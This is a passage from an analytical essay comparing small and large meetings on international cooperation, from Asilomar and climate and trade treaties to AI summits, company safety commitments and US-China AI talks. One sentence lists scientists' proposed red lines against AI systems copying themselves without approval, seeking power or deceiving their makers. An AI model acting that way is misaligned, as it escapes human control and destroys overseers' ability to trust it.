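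However, institutions tend to adopt advice they already like. The Asilomar scheme let research continue, which suited both the scientists and their funder, the NIH. The NIH might have been much slower to agree to a permanent ban. Adoption also doesn't show that the advice was good. The NIH later decided that its first guidelines had been too strict, and nobody can say whether publishing the flu papers did more good than harm, because that depends on pandemics and attacks that didn't happen.

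Who was invited also affected whether the recommendations were adopted. The scientists at Asilomar were asking themselves and their colleagues to accept the restrictions, so they knew which ones laboratories could follow. Fukuda chose people who could carry out a solution, and the two journals then did what the group asked. This is the best argument for inviting people with a stake in the outcome, but it conflicts with Sandman's argument that they should not make the decision. One way to reconcile the two is to let people with a stake work out what is feasible and let others decide how much risk to accept. The residents' panel in Cambridge did roughly that, although only after the scientists and the NIH had finished.

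### Asilomar again, 2025

In February 2025, about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the conference, and Endy was one of the organisers. The guests included ethicists, lawyers, historians and security experts as well as biologists. They discussed biological weapons, which the first conference had set aside, and the use of AI in biology.

Groups of participants wrote separate appeals, which they called "entreaties", and people signed the ones they supported rather than all voting on one statement. One entreaty opposed the creation of mirror life, organisms made of mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Immune systems might fail to recognise such organisms. Participants reached no general agreement on rules for biotechnology as a whole. This is not surprising, since the meeting had twice as many people as the one in 1975 and a much wider agenda.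 But the comparison can't show that breadth was the cause, because the 1975 participants had one urgent question, an existing pause to lift and an agency waiting for their answer.

Berg had suggested another reason the first conference would be hard to repeat. He wrote in 2008 that scientists should work out rules with the public while most of them still worked at publicly funded institutions, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. In 1975 there was almost no biotechnology industry, and the NIH could enforce the guidelines by threatening to withhold grants. The companies that build the most powerful AI systems don't depend on such grants.

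## Do a few states reach better agreements than many?

A government can make AI companies obey its laws only within its borders, so if it restrains its own developers, they may lose business to developers in other countries. Governments therefore have reason to act together, and they must decide how many of them should negotiate. Supporters of minilateral agreements would involve only the few states needed to solve the problem. According to *New Multilateralism* (2021), the political economist Miles Kahler coined the term "minilateralism" in 1992 and the journalist Moisés Naím popularised it.

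Naím proposed in *Minilateralism* (2009) finding a "magic number" for each problem, the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on it. For climate change he put it at about 20, because the 20 biggest polluters produced 75 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases. For trade he suggested the G20, because it accounted for 85 per cent of the world economy. He wanted 21 countries for nuclear proliferation and about a dozen for African poverty. Other countries could join later if they accepted the original group's rules. The political scientist David Victor had already argued for smaller climate negotiations, and Velasco and colleagues cite him on the drawbacks of opening AI summits to every country.

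Small groups have three advantages in a negotiation. The first is that fewer states can block the result. If each state independently had a 95 per cent chance of accepting a text, a group of 20 would all accept it 36 per cent of the time, but a group of 193 would do so only about once in 20,000 attempts. Bargaining also takes less effort, because 20 states form 190 pairs that might have a difference to settle, while 193 states form 18,528. Finally, members of a small group can more easily check that the others are keeping their promises.

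The veto arithmetic makes agreement look harder than it is, since negotiators rewrite a text to meet objections and many states follow their allies. Naím also exaggerated when he claimed that no large group of countries had reached a major accord on a pressing problem for more than a decade. The World Health Organization's members adopted a treaty on tobacco in 2003, and about 160 countries had joined it by the time he wrote. The three advantages are still real, but they explain why a small group might agree sooner, not why its members would stay in the agreement.

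### How many countries will stay in a treaty?

No world government exists to force countries to join a treaty or keep to it, so a lasting treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no country gains by leaving or breaking it. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett worked out how many countries such a treaty can include.

Suppose that restraint, such as cutting pollution, costs a country 8 and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 3. If three countries show restraint, each receives 3 × 3 = 9 and pays 8, so it gains 1. The other countries receive the same 9 and pay nothing.

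| Countries that hold back | Gain to each of them | Gain to each other country |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 3 |
| 2 | −2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 |

One or two countries would lose by holding back, so a treaty needs at least three members. If one of the three leaves, the other two give up as well, because each one's benefit of 2 × 3 = 6 would be less than its cost of 8. The country that left then gets nothing instead of 1, so it has reason to stay. But if a member leaves a treaty of four, the other three carry on because they still gain 1 each. The member that leaves gets 9 instead of 4, so it has reason to go. The stable treaty therefore has exactly three members, however many countries exist. In Barrett's model, the number is always the smallest whole number greater than the cost divided by the benefit, here 8 ÷ 3, or about 2.67.

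This supports the case for small agreements, because three countries can cooperate without anyone to police them, but they may achieve little. In a world of ten countries, restraint by everyone would bring each country 22, or 220 in total. The three-member treaty brings 1 to each member and 9 to each of the seven outsiders, for a total of 66, or 30 per cent of what was possible. In a world of 100 countries, the same treaty achieves 3 per cent.

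A large treaty can be stable in this model, but only if it does little good. Barrett gives an example in which each country's restraint costs it 149 and benefits every country by 1. A treaty of 150 countries is then stable, but each gains only 1. With a cost of 8 and a benefit of 3, full cooperation would bring each of the 150 countries 442, but only three would stay in the treaty.

Threatening to punish cheats doesn't solve the problem. Barrett considered a treaty in which, if one country cheats, the others abandon restraint until the cheat has made amends by showing restraint alone. While the cheat is making amends, each of the others gets a payoff of 3. If they instead forgave it and resumed cooperation at once, each would get 1 in a treaty of three countries but 4 in a treaty of four. Three countries would therefore carry out the threat, but four would rather forgive, and a country that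 expects forgiveness has no reason to comply. The result would be the same even if countries always kept their promises, because they could avoid the burden by not making any.

Barrett assumed that all countries are alike, but Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) let countries in a similar model differ in how much pollution harms them, and found that this did not produce larger stable treaties. Real treaties are bigger than these models suggest. In the lecture notes *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, Harstad puts the average environmental agreement at 25 countries. Some of these agreements may be large because they require little of their members. Others put countries that stay outside at a disadvantage, which Barrett's basic model leaves out.

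The model also shows that a small meeting of the kind Naím proposes doesn't prevent free riding among the states that attend. The 20 biggest polluters could solve most of the problem if they all acted. But if the 20 were alike, with the costs and benefits in the example, 17 of them would still do better by letting the other three act.

### Does a broad agreement have to be shallow?

Many political scientists believe that states must choose between an agreement's breadth (how many states join) and its depth (how much it requires them to change). Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that organisations should begin with the states most willing to cooperate and admit others as they become more willing. Michael Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) explains their reasoning with an example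 of eleven states that pollute the same body of water and vote on a single limit for all members.

Suppose the cleanest of eleven states wants to emit one unit of pollution, the next cleanest two, and so on up to eleven. If all eleven join an agreement and the majority decides, the limit will be six units, the level the middle state prefers. If only the five cleanest join, it will be three. The smaller agreement is stricter, but it doesn't necessarily reduce pollution more. Without any agreement, the states emit 66 units in total. A limit of three for the cleanest five reduces this to 63, because only two of them have to cut anything. A limit of six for all eleven would reduce it to 51, if the cleaner states didn't use the limit as an excuse to pollute more and the dirtier ones signed, which they might refuse to do.

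Gilligan's main objection is that the trade-off depends on giving every member the same limit. If two states care about clean water and a third doesn't, the first two can set strict limits for themselves and a looser one for the third. Letting the first two pollute more wouldn't make the treaty more attractive to the third, so they can include it without weakening their own commitments.

He illustrates this with a bargaining model of five states. Without a treaty, four would emit 1 unit each and the fifth would emit 2. A treaty among the first four lowers total pollution from 6 units to about 3.5. A treaty among all five is deeper as well as broader, lowering the total to about 2.2, because the fifth state cuts its emissions to 1.34 and three of the others cut theirs further in return, from 0.33 each to 0.11. But the fifth state would be better off if the others excluded it, because it would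 benefit from their cuts without making any. Gilligan rules this out by assuming that no treaty takes effect unless every invited state accepts it, though he acknowledges that real treaties rarely work this way.

Gilligan therefore shows that a reluctant member need not weaken the other members' commitments, but Barrett's question of why it would join remains open. Agreements that give members different duties also take longer to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every state the same terms gives some states more incentive than they need, because compliance is easier for them, but that negotiating a separate deal for each pair of states requires much more bargaining.

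Several large institutions began with a broad membership rather than a committed few. Gilligan points out that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60 per cent of the market economies of the time. Its founders did not exclude countries for being too protectionist, and soon admitted India, one of the most protectionist of all. Trade is an easier case than pollution, though, because members can deny lower tariffs to countries that stay out.

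Later research also suggests that the trade-off does not always hold. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) call the idea "too simple and probably misleading" in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, because depth has several dimensions. For example, an agreement could require thorough inspections without requiring deep cuts. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that the trade-off exists for a group's first trade agreement but not for later ones. It exists for the first, they argue, because larger groups of states have more varied preferences.

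The trade-off is most likely when a rule has to be the same for everyone. Gilligan's example is the euro, because countries that share a currency can't each set their own money supply. A ban on training AI models above a certain size would be similar, since an exemption for one country would defeat its purpose. Governments could more easily agree on duties that differ between countries for inspections, incident reports or spending on safety research.

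### How the ozone treaty grew

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that a treaty can begin with a few dozen states and become universal without weakening its requirements. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 1987. When it took effect in 1989, Gilligan notes, the 29 member states and the European Community accounted for 82 per cent of the world's CFC consumption. The treaty's rules gave this share more weight than the number of members, requiring only 11 ratifications, but from countries that together used at least two-thirds of the chemicals.

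Poorer countries were slower to join. Only fourteen developing countries were members by 1989, as Kahler records in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (1992). In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes, and China and India joined within two years. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty, and the members had tightened its limits several times.

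Barrett gives two reasons for this success, and neither is that the treaty started small. First, a ban benefited each industrial country so much, relative to its cost, that the country would have wanted one even if no other country had acted. Second, members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members. In the example with a cost of 8 and a benefit of 3, a country that leaves a treaty of four or more saves 8 and loses 3, so it gains 5. If leaving also costs it more than 5 in lost trade, it will stay, however large the treaty becomes. The restrictions also helped stop companies from moving production to countries outside the treaty.

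Trade restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them. Three small countries that stopped trading with the rest of the world would mostly harm themselves, but a group that controls most of a market can hurt outsiders with little harm to its members. This supports starting with the countries that matter most, as Naím suggested. But the United Nations Environment Programme had opened the ozone negotiations to all countries, so the first members were those willing to sign, not those an organiser had picked. Velasco and colleagues suggest that the treaty also succeeded partly because its subject was so clearly defined.

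### Copenhagen and Paris

At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, a small group of leaders negotiated an agreement that the full conference did not adopt. More than 190 countries had failed to agree on a text in two weeks of talks. On the last day, leaders of about 25 countries tried to draft one, and President Obama settled the crucial points with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. He announced the deal to reporters before most delegations had seen it. Several countries, including Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and Tuvalu, objected to its content, how it was reached, or both. Because the conference worked by consensus, it only "took note" of the Copenhagen Accord, which therefore had no formal status as a conference decision.

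More than a hundred countries later associated themselves with the Copenhagen Accord anyway, and a year after Copenhagen the conference in Cancún adopted most of its main points, with only Bolivia objecting. The Mexican hosts had consulted widely. This suggests that part of the resistance in Copenhagen was to the procedure, although governments also had a year to get used to the content.

The Copenhagen Accord also shows that having few negotiators doesn't guarantee strong commitments. Five leaders made the final deal, but it contained no binding emissions cuts, only a list where each country could enter its own target. Neither the United States nor China was willing to accept more. A small group can leave out reluctant countries that contribute little to the problem, but not the two largest polluters.

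In Paris in 2015, all 196 parties to the UN climate convention adopted a treaty by consensus. The French hosts held many small consultations but kept bringing revised drafts back to the full membership. The two largest emitters had also announced their targets together a year earlier, and that bargain helped to produce the wider agreement.

The Paris Agreement requires each country to set a target, report on its progress and submit a new target every five years, but it does not require countries to meet their targets. By most estimates, the first pledges would still have let the world warm by around three degrees Celsius by 2100, though the treaty's goal was to keep warming well below two. Defenders of the agreement can reply that regular reviews were meant to strengthen the pledges over time.

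The Paris Agreement is an imperfect test of Gilligan's argument. In his model, countries accept different duties as part of a bargain, in which one country cuts more because another has agreed to cut too. Under Paris, each country set its own target, so it could promise what it already planned to do. Almost every country stayed in because the treaty required little of them, as Barrett's model would predict. Even so, President Trump withdrew the United States in 2020, and he ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025 after President Biden had rejoined.

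### The Green Room

The WTO makes most of its decisions by consensus, so a group of members that negotiates separately still needs everyone else's agreement. For decades, officials have invited perhaps 20 to 40 delegations to bargain first in "Green Room" meetings. Supporters argue that more than a hundred governments can't draft a text together.

Ministers met in Seattle in 1999 to launch a new round of trade talks, and the organisers left most developing countries out of the Green Room. African ministers complained publicly that they had been shut out and said they could not join a consensus under those conditions. Latin American and Caribbean ministers gave a similar warning. The meeting ended without an agreement, partly for other reasons: the United States and the European Union disagreed about farm subsidies, President Clinton had angered developing countries by suggesting trade sanctions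 to enforce labour standards, and protesters had blocked the streets. But after the revolt, there was no chance that the excluded members would simply approve what the others had settled.

Officials kept the Green Room meetings and promised to tell other members more about them. Negotiating in a smaller group did not ensure success either. In July 2008, seven WTO members, including the United States, the European Union, China and India, spent days trying to settle the main disputes among themselves. They failed, mainly because the United States could not agree with India and China on how far developing countries could raise tariffs to protect their farmers from a surge of imports.

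In 2013 all members of the World Trade Organization agreed on a treaty to speed up customs procedures. Each developing country can decide when to take on many of the treaty's duties, and can delay some until it receives help. This fits Gilligan's view that a broad agreement can still have substance if its members take on different duties. But faster customs checks also benefit the country that introduces them, so members had less reason to free ride.

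### Who drafts and who has to sign

The drafters in Copenhagen and Seattle made the mistake of negotiating as if only their own consent mattered, when they would also need the consent of states that had taken no part. A group avoids this problem if its members can carry out the agreement alone. *Debating "Minilateralism"* (2009), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, faulted Naím and the critics of his proposal for all but ignoring questions of legality. In general a treaty binds only the states that accept it, so an agreement among 20 countries places no duties on the other 173.

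Excluded countries may object even when nobody needs their signature. Carnegie Council's *Is Multilateralism Dead?* (2013) gives the usual reply that an undemocratic deal on something as important as climate change is better than none. This is convincing when the members accept the burdens and outsiders share the benefits. In Barrett's example, each outsider gains 9 while each member gains only 1, so the outsiders have little reason to complain, except that the treaty doesn't do enough. The reply is much weaker if members write rules that place the burdens on others. An agreement by a few countries to stop their own companies from building dangerous AI systems would protect everybody. If the same countries also refused to sell advanced computer chips to anyone else, outsiders might lose medical and economic benefits without having had a say.

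### When are a few states enough for AI?

Most of the companies that build the most capable AI models are based in the United States or China. In Barrett's model, two countries are a special case because they can always sustain mutual restraint if both would gain from it. Neither can abandon restraint and still benefit from the other's. An agreement between the two governments to limit the most dangerous kinds of training could therefore be stable and cover most of the problem.

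Three of the model's assumptions may not hold. It treats the countries as identical, but a government that thinks its companies are about to win a decisive lead has less to gain from restraint. It assumes that each country can see what the other does, but a secret training run may be harder to detect than a rise in emissions. It also assumes that countries care enough about the future to give up a quick advantage. American and Chinese officials would have to deal with all three problems before having so few parties helped them much.

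The right number depends on what the agreement is for. Velasco and colleagues want the core group at AI summits to include countries with strong AI capabilities, authority over leading developers, expert talent or developed regulation. Their 16 suggested members include Australia, Spain and Italy, which may have useful experience of regulation but couldn't stop a frontier developer in another country. The European Union and five of its member states take up six of the 16 places. The list leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. This list might suit a group writing safety standards, but a group trying to control the supply of chips would need different members.

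A small group can also lack a country it needs. Velasco and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the international network of AI safety institutes, which they say included nine countries and the European Union but not China. Like-minded governments find it easier to agree and could usefully share methods for testing models, but they could not prevent a race with a country outside the group.

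An AI agreement may also need to cover a larger share of the activity than the ozone treaty did at first. Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of CFCs in the air, so a treaty that covered 82 per cent of consumption could do a lot of good. If one uncontrolled AI system could cause a global catastrophe, restraint by four out of five developers might not be enough. If each country outside an agreement independently had a 1 per cent chance per year of allowing such a catastrophe, ten of them would create an annual risk of nearly 10 per cent. Developers might also move their data centres to those countries, just as CFC producers might have moved their factories.

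This makes the spread of AI the main threat to a small agreement. If three countries can build the most dangerous systems, Barrett's three-member treaty includes all of them and achieves all the possible gain. If 20 countries can build them and the costs and benefits stay the same, the stable treaty still has three members, but it leaves out the other 17 and achieves only 15 per cent of the possible gain.

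The founding members could prepare for this by letting others join from the start, as Naím proposed, and by offering members benefits such as access to chips and safety research, as the ozone treaty's members offered money and trade. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* describes a model in which a small treaty can grow large over time. Countries that join later may accept rules they did not write if the benefits are large enough, but they may also resent the countries that kept them out.

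Inviting new members works less well if finished models spread, rather than the ability to build them. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, lets anyone with suitable computers run and change it. A few governments could agree to test models for dangerous abilities before their companies publish them. But after publication, people in any country may have copies, and governments can't get those back through either a small treaty or a universal one.

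## What have small and large meetings on AI achieved?

No treaty yet limits who can build the most dangerous AI systems or how. Meetings on AI since 2023 have produced declarations, company promises and expert reports, whose effects are harder to measure than a fall in CFC consumption. The table compares the four summits in the series that began at Bletchley Park with four other efforts.

| Meeting | Size and participants | What was private | Scope | Product | Later compliance |
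|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | About 150 people from governments, companies, research and civil society | Most discussion | Dangers of the most advanced AI | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU; a scientific report | Report appeared; declaration set few duties |
| Seoul, May 2024 | About 28 countries and the EU, with companies and researchers | Most discussion | Safety, innovation, inclusion | Safety commitments by 16 companies, later 20 | 12 of 20 had published safety frameworks by 2025 |
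| Paris, February 2025 | More than 1,000 people | Leaders' talks | Five workstreams, one partly on safety | Statement with about 60 signatories, without the US and UK | Little to check |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 250,000 expected, including the public | Some sessions for leaders and executives | Seven themes, with an emphasis on development | Declaration with about 90 signatories; voluntary company promises | Too early to judge |
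| International Dialogues on AI Safety, since 2023 | A few dozen people at most, mainly scientists | Discussion | Extreme risks | Signed statements | No clear case of adoption |
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | 40 experts | Working discussions | AI outside the military | Yearly report | Advice only |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Open to all 193 member states | Little | AI outside the military | Summary by the co-chairs | No commitments |
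| White House accord, September 2026 | The president and six companies | Discussion | Companies' control of their own AI | Voluntary accord | Too early to judge |

The attendance figures measure different things. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) reports Indian officials' estimate for New Delhi, which includes exhibition visitors, who had no say in the declaration.

### What the first two summits produced

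The governments at Bletchley Park, including those of the United States and China, declared that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. They promised to study the risks together and meet again, and did both. But the declaration didn't require any country to restrain AI developers, so it was what is called a shallow agreement when describing treaties.

The summit's most lasting product is probably the scientific report on AI safety that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, agreed to lead. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in 2025 and 2026. However, Chatham House notes that the United States did not back the report.

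Some results that people credit to the Bletchley Park summit came before it. Velasco, in *The AI Summit Series*, lists the launch of national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, among the achievements of the first two summits. She also points out that governments announced the first institutes before the Bletchley summit began. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced his a week earlier. The approaching summit may well have hurried him, but in that case the cause was the deadline rather than anything said at the meeting.

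At the Seoul summit, leaders met online on 21 May 2024 and ministers met in person the next day. China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement, which 27 countries and the EU supported. The agenda was more focused than those of later summits, but that was not enough to keep the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, behind the same text.

The Seoul summit is better known for its Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and four more joined later. Velasco argues that this could not have happened at a meeting built around states, such as the G7. If she is right, the summit succeeded because the hosts gave companies a formal role, so the choice of participants mattered more than the size of the meeting.

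### Did the companies keep their Seoul promises?

The companies made three main promises. Each would publish a framework for managing severe risks before the Paris summit. The framework would set thresholds, meaning levels of risk that the company considered intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or release the model.

The first promise is the easiest to check. METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Three of the 20 signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had published one before the summit, and nine of the other 17 did so afterwards.

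The timing suggests that the promise made a difference. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published in the first ten days of February 2025, just before or as the Paris summit opened. A crowded summit that itself produced little on safety thus helped to enforce a promise made at an earlier one, because no company wanted to arrive without having published.

A published document is not necessarily useful. xAI, for example, released only a draft, which applied to future models and not to those it was then developing. The company promised a final version within three months but took about six.

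The second promise is hard to break, because each company chooses its own thresholds. Suppose one company decides that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe is intolerable, and another sets its threshold at one in ten. If the first company underestimated the risk, both could release a model with a one-in-fifty chance of causing a catastrophe without either having to admit breaking its promise. To check whether a company had kept its promise, outsiders would need to see its risk estimates as well as its thresholds.

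That makes openness about testing important, and the record on openness is also mixed. The companies had also promised to tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published no safety information about it until weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, which Google denied. But the British and American institutes did test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024, much as the governments and companies at Bletchley Park had envisaged.

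The third promise requires the most of companies, since keeping it could mean giving up a valuable product, and it is also the most exposed to free riding. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Seoul text contains no such exception. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it would publicly acknowledge the change. Still, the clause shows how a promise that each company makes separately can come to depend on what the others do.

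### Paris and New Delhi

About 60 countries and international bodies, including China, signed the Paris statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The American and British governments refused, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government thought the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

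These objections conflict. A narrower statement about dangerous AI might have persuaded Britain to sign but given the United States more to object to, so returning to the Bletchley Park approach might not have regained both signatures.

The Paris summit disappointed people who came for a safety agreement, but President Macron may have been satisfied with its other results. The French hosts helped to launch Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest with initial funding of $400 million, and Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI.

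The New Delhi summit's declaration attracted even more signatures, about 90, but contained no binding commitments. Companies volunteered to share anonymised information on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. This could be useful, especially to people whose languages developers have neglected. But companies can do both without giving up or delaying a product, so the promise is shallower than the one about thresholds at Seoul.

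### Did the summits lose focus because they grew?

During the New Delhi summit, Chatham House argued that the event was "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas" to produce a meaningful agreement. It wants experts and regional groups to work out solutions in smaller gatherings, then use large gatherings to spread those solutions. Velasco had made a similar case before the Paris summit. Safety was the only subject at Bletchley Park, one of three themes at Seoul and part of one of five workstreams at Paris.

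Velasco gives several reasons against a long summit agenda. Ministers and executives can't prepare properly for many subjects at once, and they may stop coming if a summit resembles the G20 or other meetings that compete for their time. A poorer host would struggle to take over a long agenda. Promises on unrelated subjects also pile up from one summit to the next until nobody can keep track of them. Velasco wrote before the Paris summit, so its weak result on safety is stronger evidence for her argument than it would be if she had explained it afterwards.

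However, the number of people attending can't be the whole explanation. The British government published the Bletchley Park declaration on the first day of that summit, and the companies' Seoul commitments also appeared on the first day, so officials and companies must have settled most of the wording beforehand. A huge crowd in New Delhi would not have hindered officials who exchanged drafts before the summit, but having to satisfy 90 governments might have.

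Elections offer another explanation. Between Seoul and Paris, Britain changed its government and President Trump replaced President Biden, whose main executive order on AI he revoked on his first day. An American administration that opposed new rules would probably have objected to a safety declaration at a meeting of any size. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump was still rejecting "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, his administration's preferred term for AI.)

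The hosts' aims may explain both the size of the summits and their results. Britain wanted to discuss catastrophic risks, so it kept the guest list short. France wanted investment. According to Chatham House, India wanted to advertise its technology industry and speak for countries that depend on American or Chinese AI. It therefore had good reason to attract a large crowd. A French summit limited to a hundred investors would not have produced a safety declaration, despite being small.

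The first promises were also the easiest. Governments could agree at Bletchley Park that AI might be dangerous without agreeing what to do about it. If negotiators start with the easiest promises and move on to harder ones, agreement will be harder to reach at each summit, even with the same guests and agenda. This explanation also fits the companies, since most found publishing a framework easier than cancelling a model would be.

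Four summits are too few to separate these explanations. They can be ranked in 24 ways, so a random ranking by results on safety would have about a 4 per cent chance of exactly matching their order by size. Even an exact match wouldn't show that crowding was the cause, because the same ranking would also match the order of the dates and, roughly, the breadth of the agendas. It also isn't clear that the match exists. Between Seoul and Bletchley Park, someone who values company promises above declarations would put Seoul first, while someone who cares most about having China and the United States on the same text would put Bletchley Park first.

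The summits can still disprove some sweeping claims. Rivals signed a joint text at Bletchley Park, a meeting of moderate size, and the huge New Delhi event gathered many signatures. But we can't tell from either summit how much its results would have changed if the organisers had invited half as many people.

Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Agendas and guest lists have mostly grown together so far, so a summit with a narrow agenda and a long guest list would help to distinguish the effect of scope from that of size. Velasco suggests that hosts agree on objectives for several years at a time and keep the same working groups between summits. That would make it harder for each new host government to start again with its own subject. A host that mainly wanted to promote its own industry would also be less willing to pay for the event.

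### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues are much closer than any summit to the small expert meeting that supporters have in mind. Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit. Further meetings followed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Scientists from China and the West, along with some governance specialists, talk in private for a few days and then publish a statement under their own names. The Safe AI Forum organises the Dialogues. Its leader, Fynn Heide, co-wrote Guest and colleagues' guide to such meetings.

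The statements are more specific than the summit declarations. At Ditchley Park, the signatories wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed five red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or persistently deceive its makers about its abilities. In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to pay for independent research on how to verify an agreement. In Shanghai in 2025, they asked developers to give strong evidence of safety before releasing a model.

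No major developer seems to have adopted the one-third target. A few months before the first meeting, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling highly capable AI, but it dissolved the team in May 2024.

Other requests resemble what governments and companies later did. Two months after the Beijing meeting, the companies at Seoul agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but each company would set its own, whereas the scientists had wanted common limits. The warning channel that China and the United States agreed to create in 2026 looks like a modest version of the emergency planning the scientists proposed in Venice. But regulators and researchers elsewhere were promoting the same ideas, so the resemblance doesn't show where governments got them.

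Any influence the Dialogues have on policy probably comes through their participants. Bengio helped to convene them and led the scientific report for governments, so he could have carried an argument from one to the other without anyone recording it. The Pugwash scientists needed years to influence policy in this way, so it is too soon to call the Dialogues a failure. But supporters can't yet cite them as proof that private scientific meetings change AI policy.

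### Forty experts and 193 governments

The UN has tried to combine a small expert group with a large political one. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 people who serve in a personal capacity, no more than two of them from the same country or institution. The panel summarises research in a yearly report but may not tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, lets every member state discuss the findings.

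Every government had a say in choosing the panel's members, but not all were satisfied. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against.

This casts doubt on Chatham House's hope that scientist-led bodies can take some of the politics out of AI. The American government rejected the panel's membership before it had published anything, so the government can't have been objecting to the science. Scientists may agree across borders more easily than diplomats, but politicians still decide whether to take their advice.

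The Global Dialogue avoids deadlock by not negotiating a joint text. Instead, its co-chairs write a summary that states don't have to approve or follow. The General Assembly also excluded military uses from the remit of both bodies, which may have made them easier to create. China and the United States can therefore exchange views on civilian AI at the Dialogue, but must discuss weapons elsewhere.

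### An accord among seven signatories

The White House accord of September 2026 had far fewer parties than any of the summit declarations. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them.

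An auditor could make this accord more useful than the Seoul commitments, under which companies largely report on themselves. But the accord is voluntary and courts can't enforce it. It also matters who chooses the auditor and whether the public sees the results, since an auditor who relies on the company for future work has a reason to be lenient.

The accord also shows that a small group can leave out most of those who need to comply. Six American companies can reach agreement quickly in part because they don't have to persuade any Chinese developers, but leaving those developers out may also make the accord hard to keep.

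### Washington and Beijing

Talks between the American and Chinese governments have the fewest parties. Officials first met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. But in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

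Trump and Xi agreed at the White House in September 2026 to start a new AI dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The two governments give different dates for the dialogue's first meeting. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, citing the American administration, describes the November meeting as the inaugural one. China's commerce ministry said that the first dialogue had already happened during trade talks in the United States that September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

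The US and China also disagree about what the dialogue is for. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention this. Yeni Şafak reports that China's foreign ministry welcomed the talks but wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI. Trump rejects global regulation, so he may see a bilateral meeting as a way to avoid a wider agreement, while China may see it as a step towards one.

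The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways: that humans must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

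VOA reports that the agreement appears in no written statement released after the talks, so nobody outside them can settle which version the leaders meant. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI in general. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work. Biden and Xi also talked in private, but they published what they had agreed, so the conclusion of a confidential meeting doesn't have to rest on one participant's memory.

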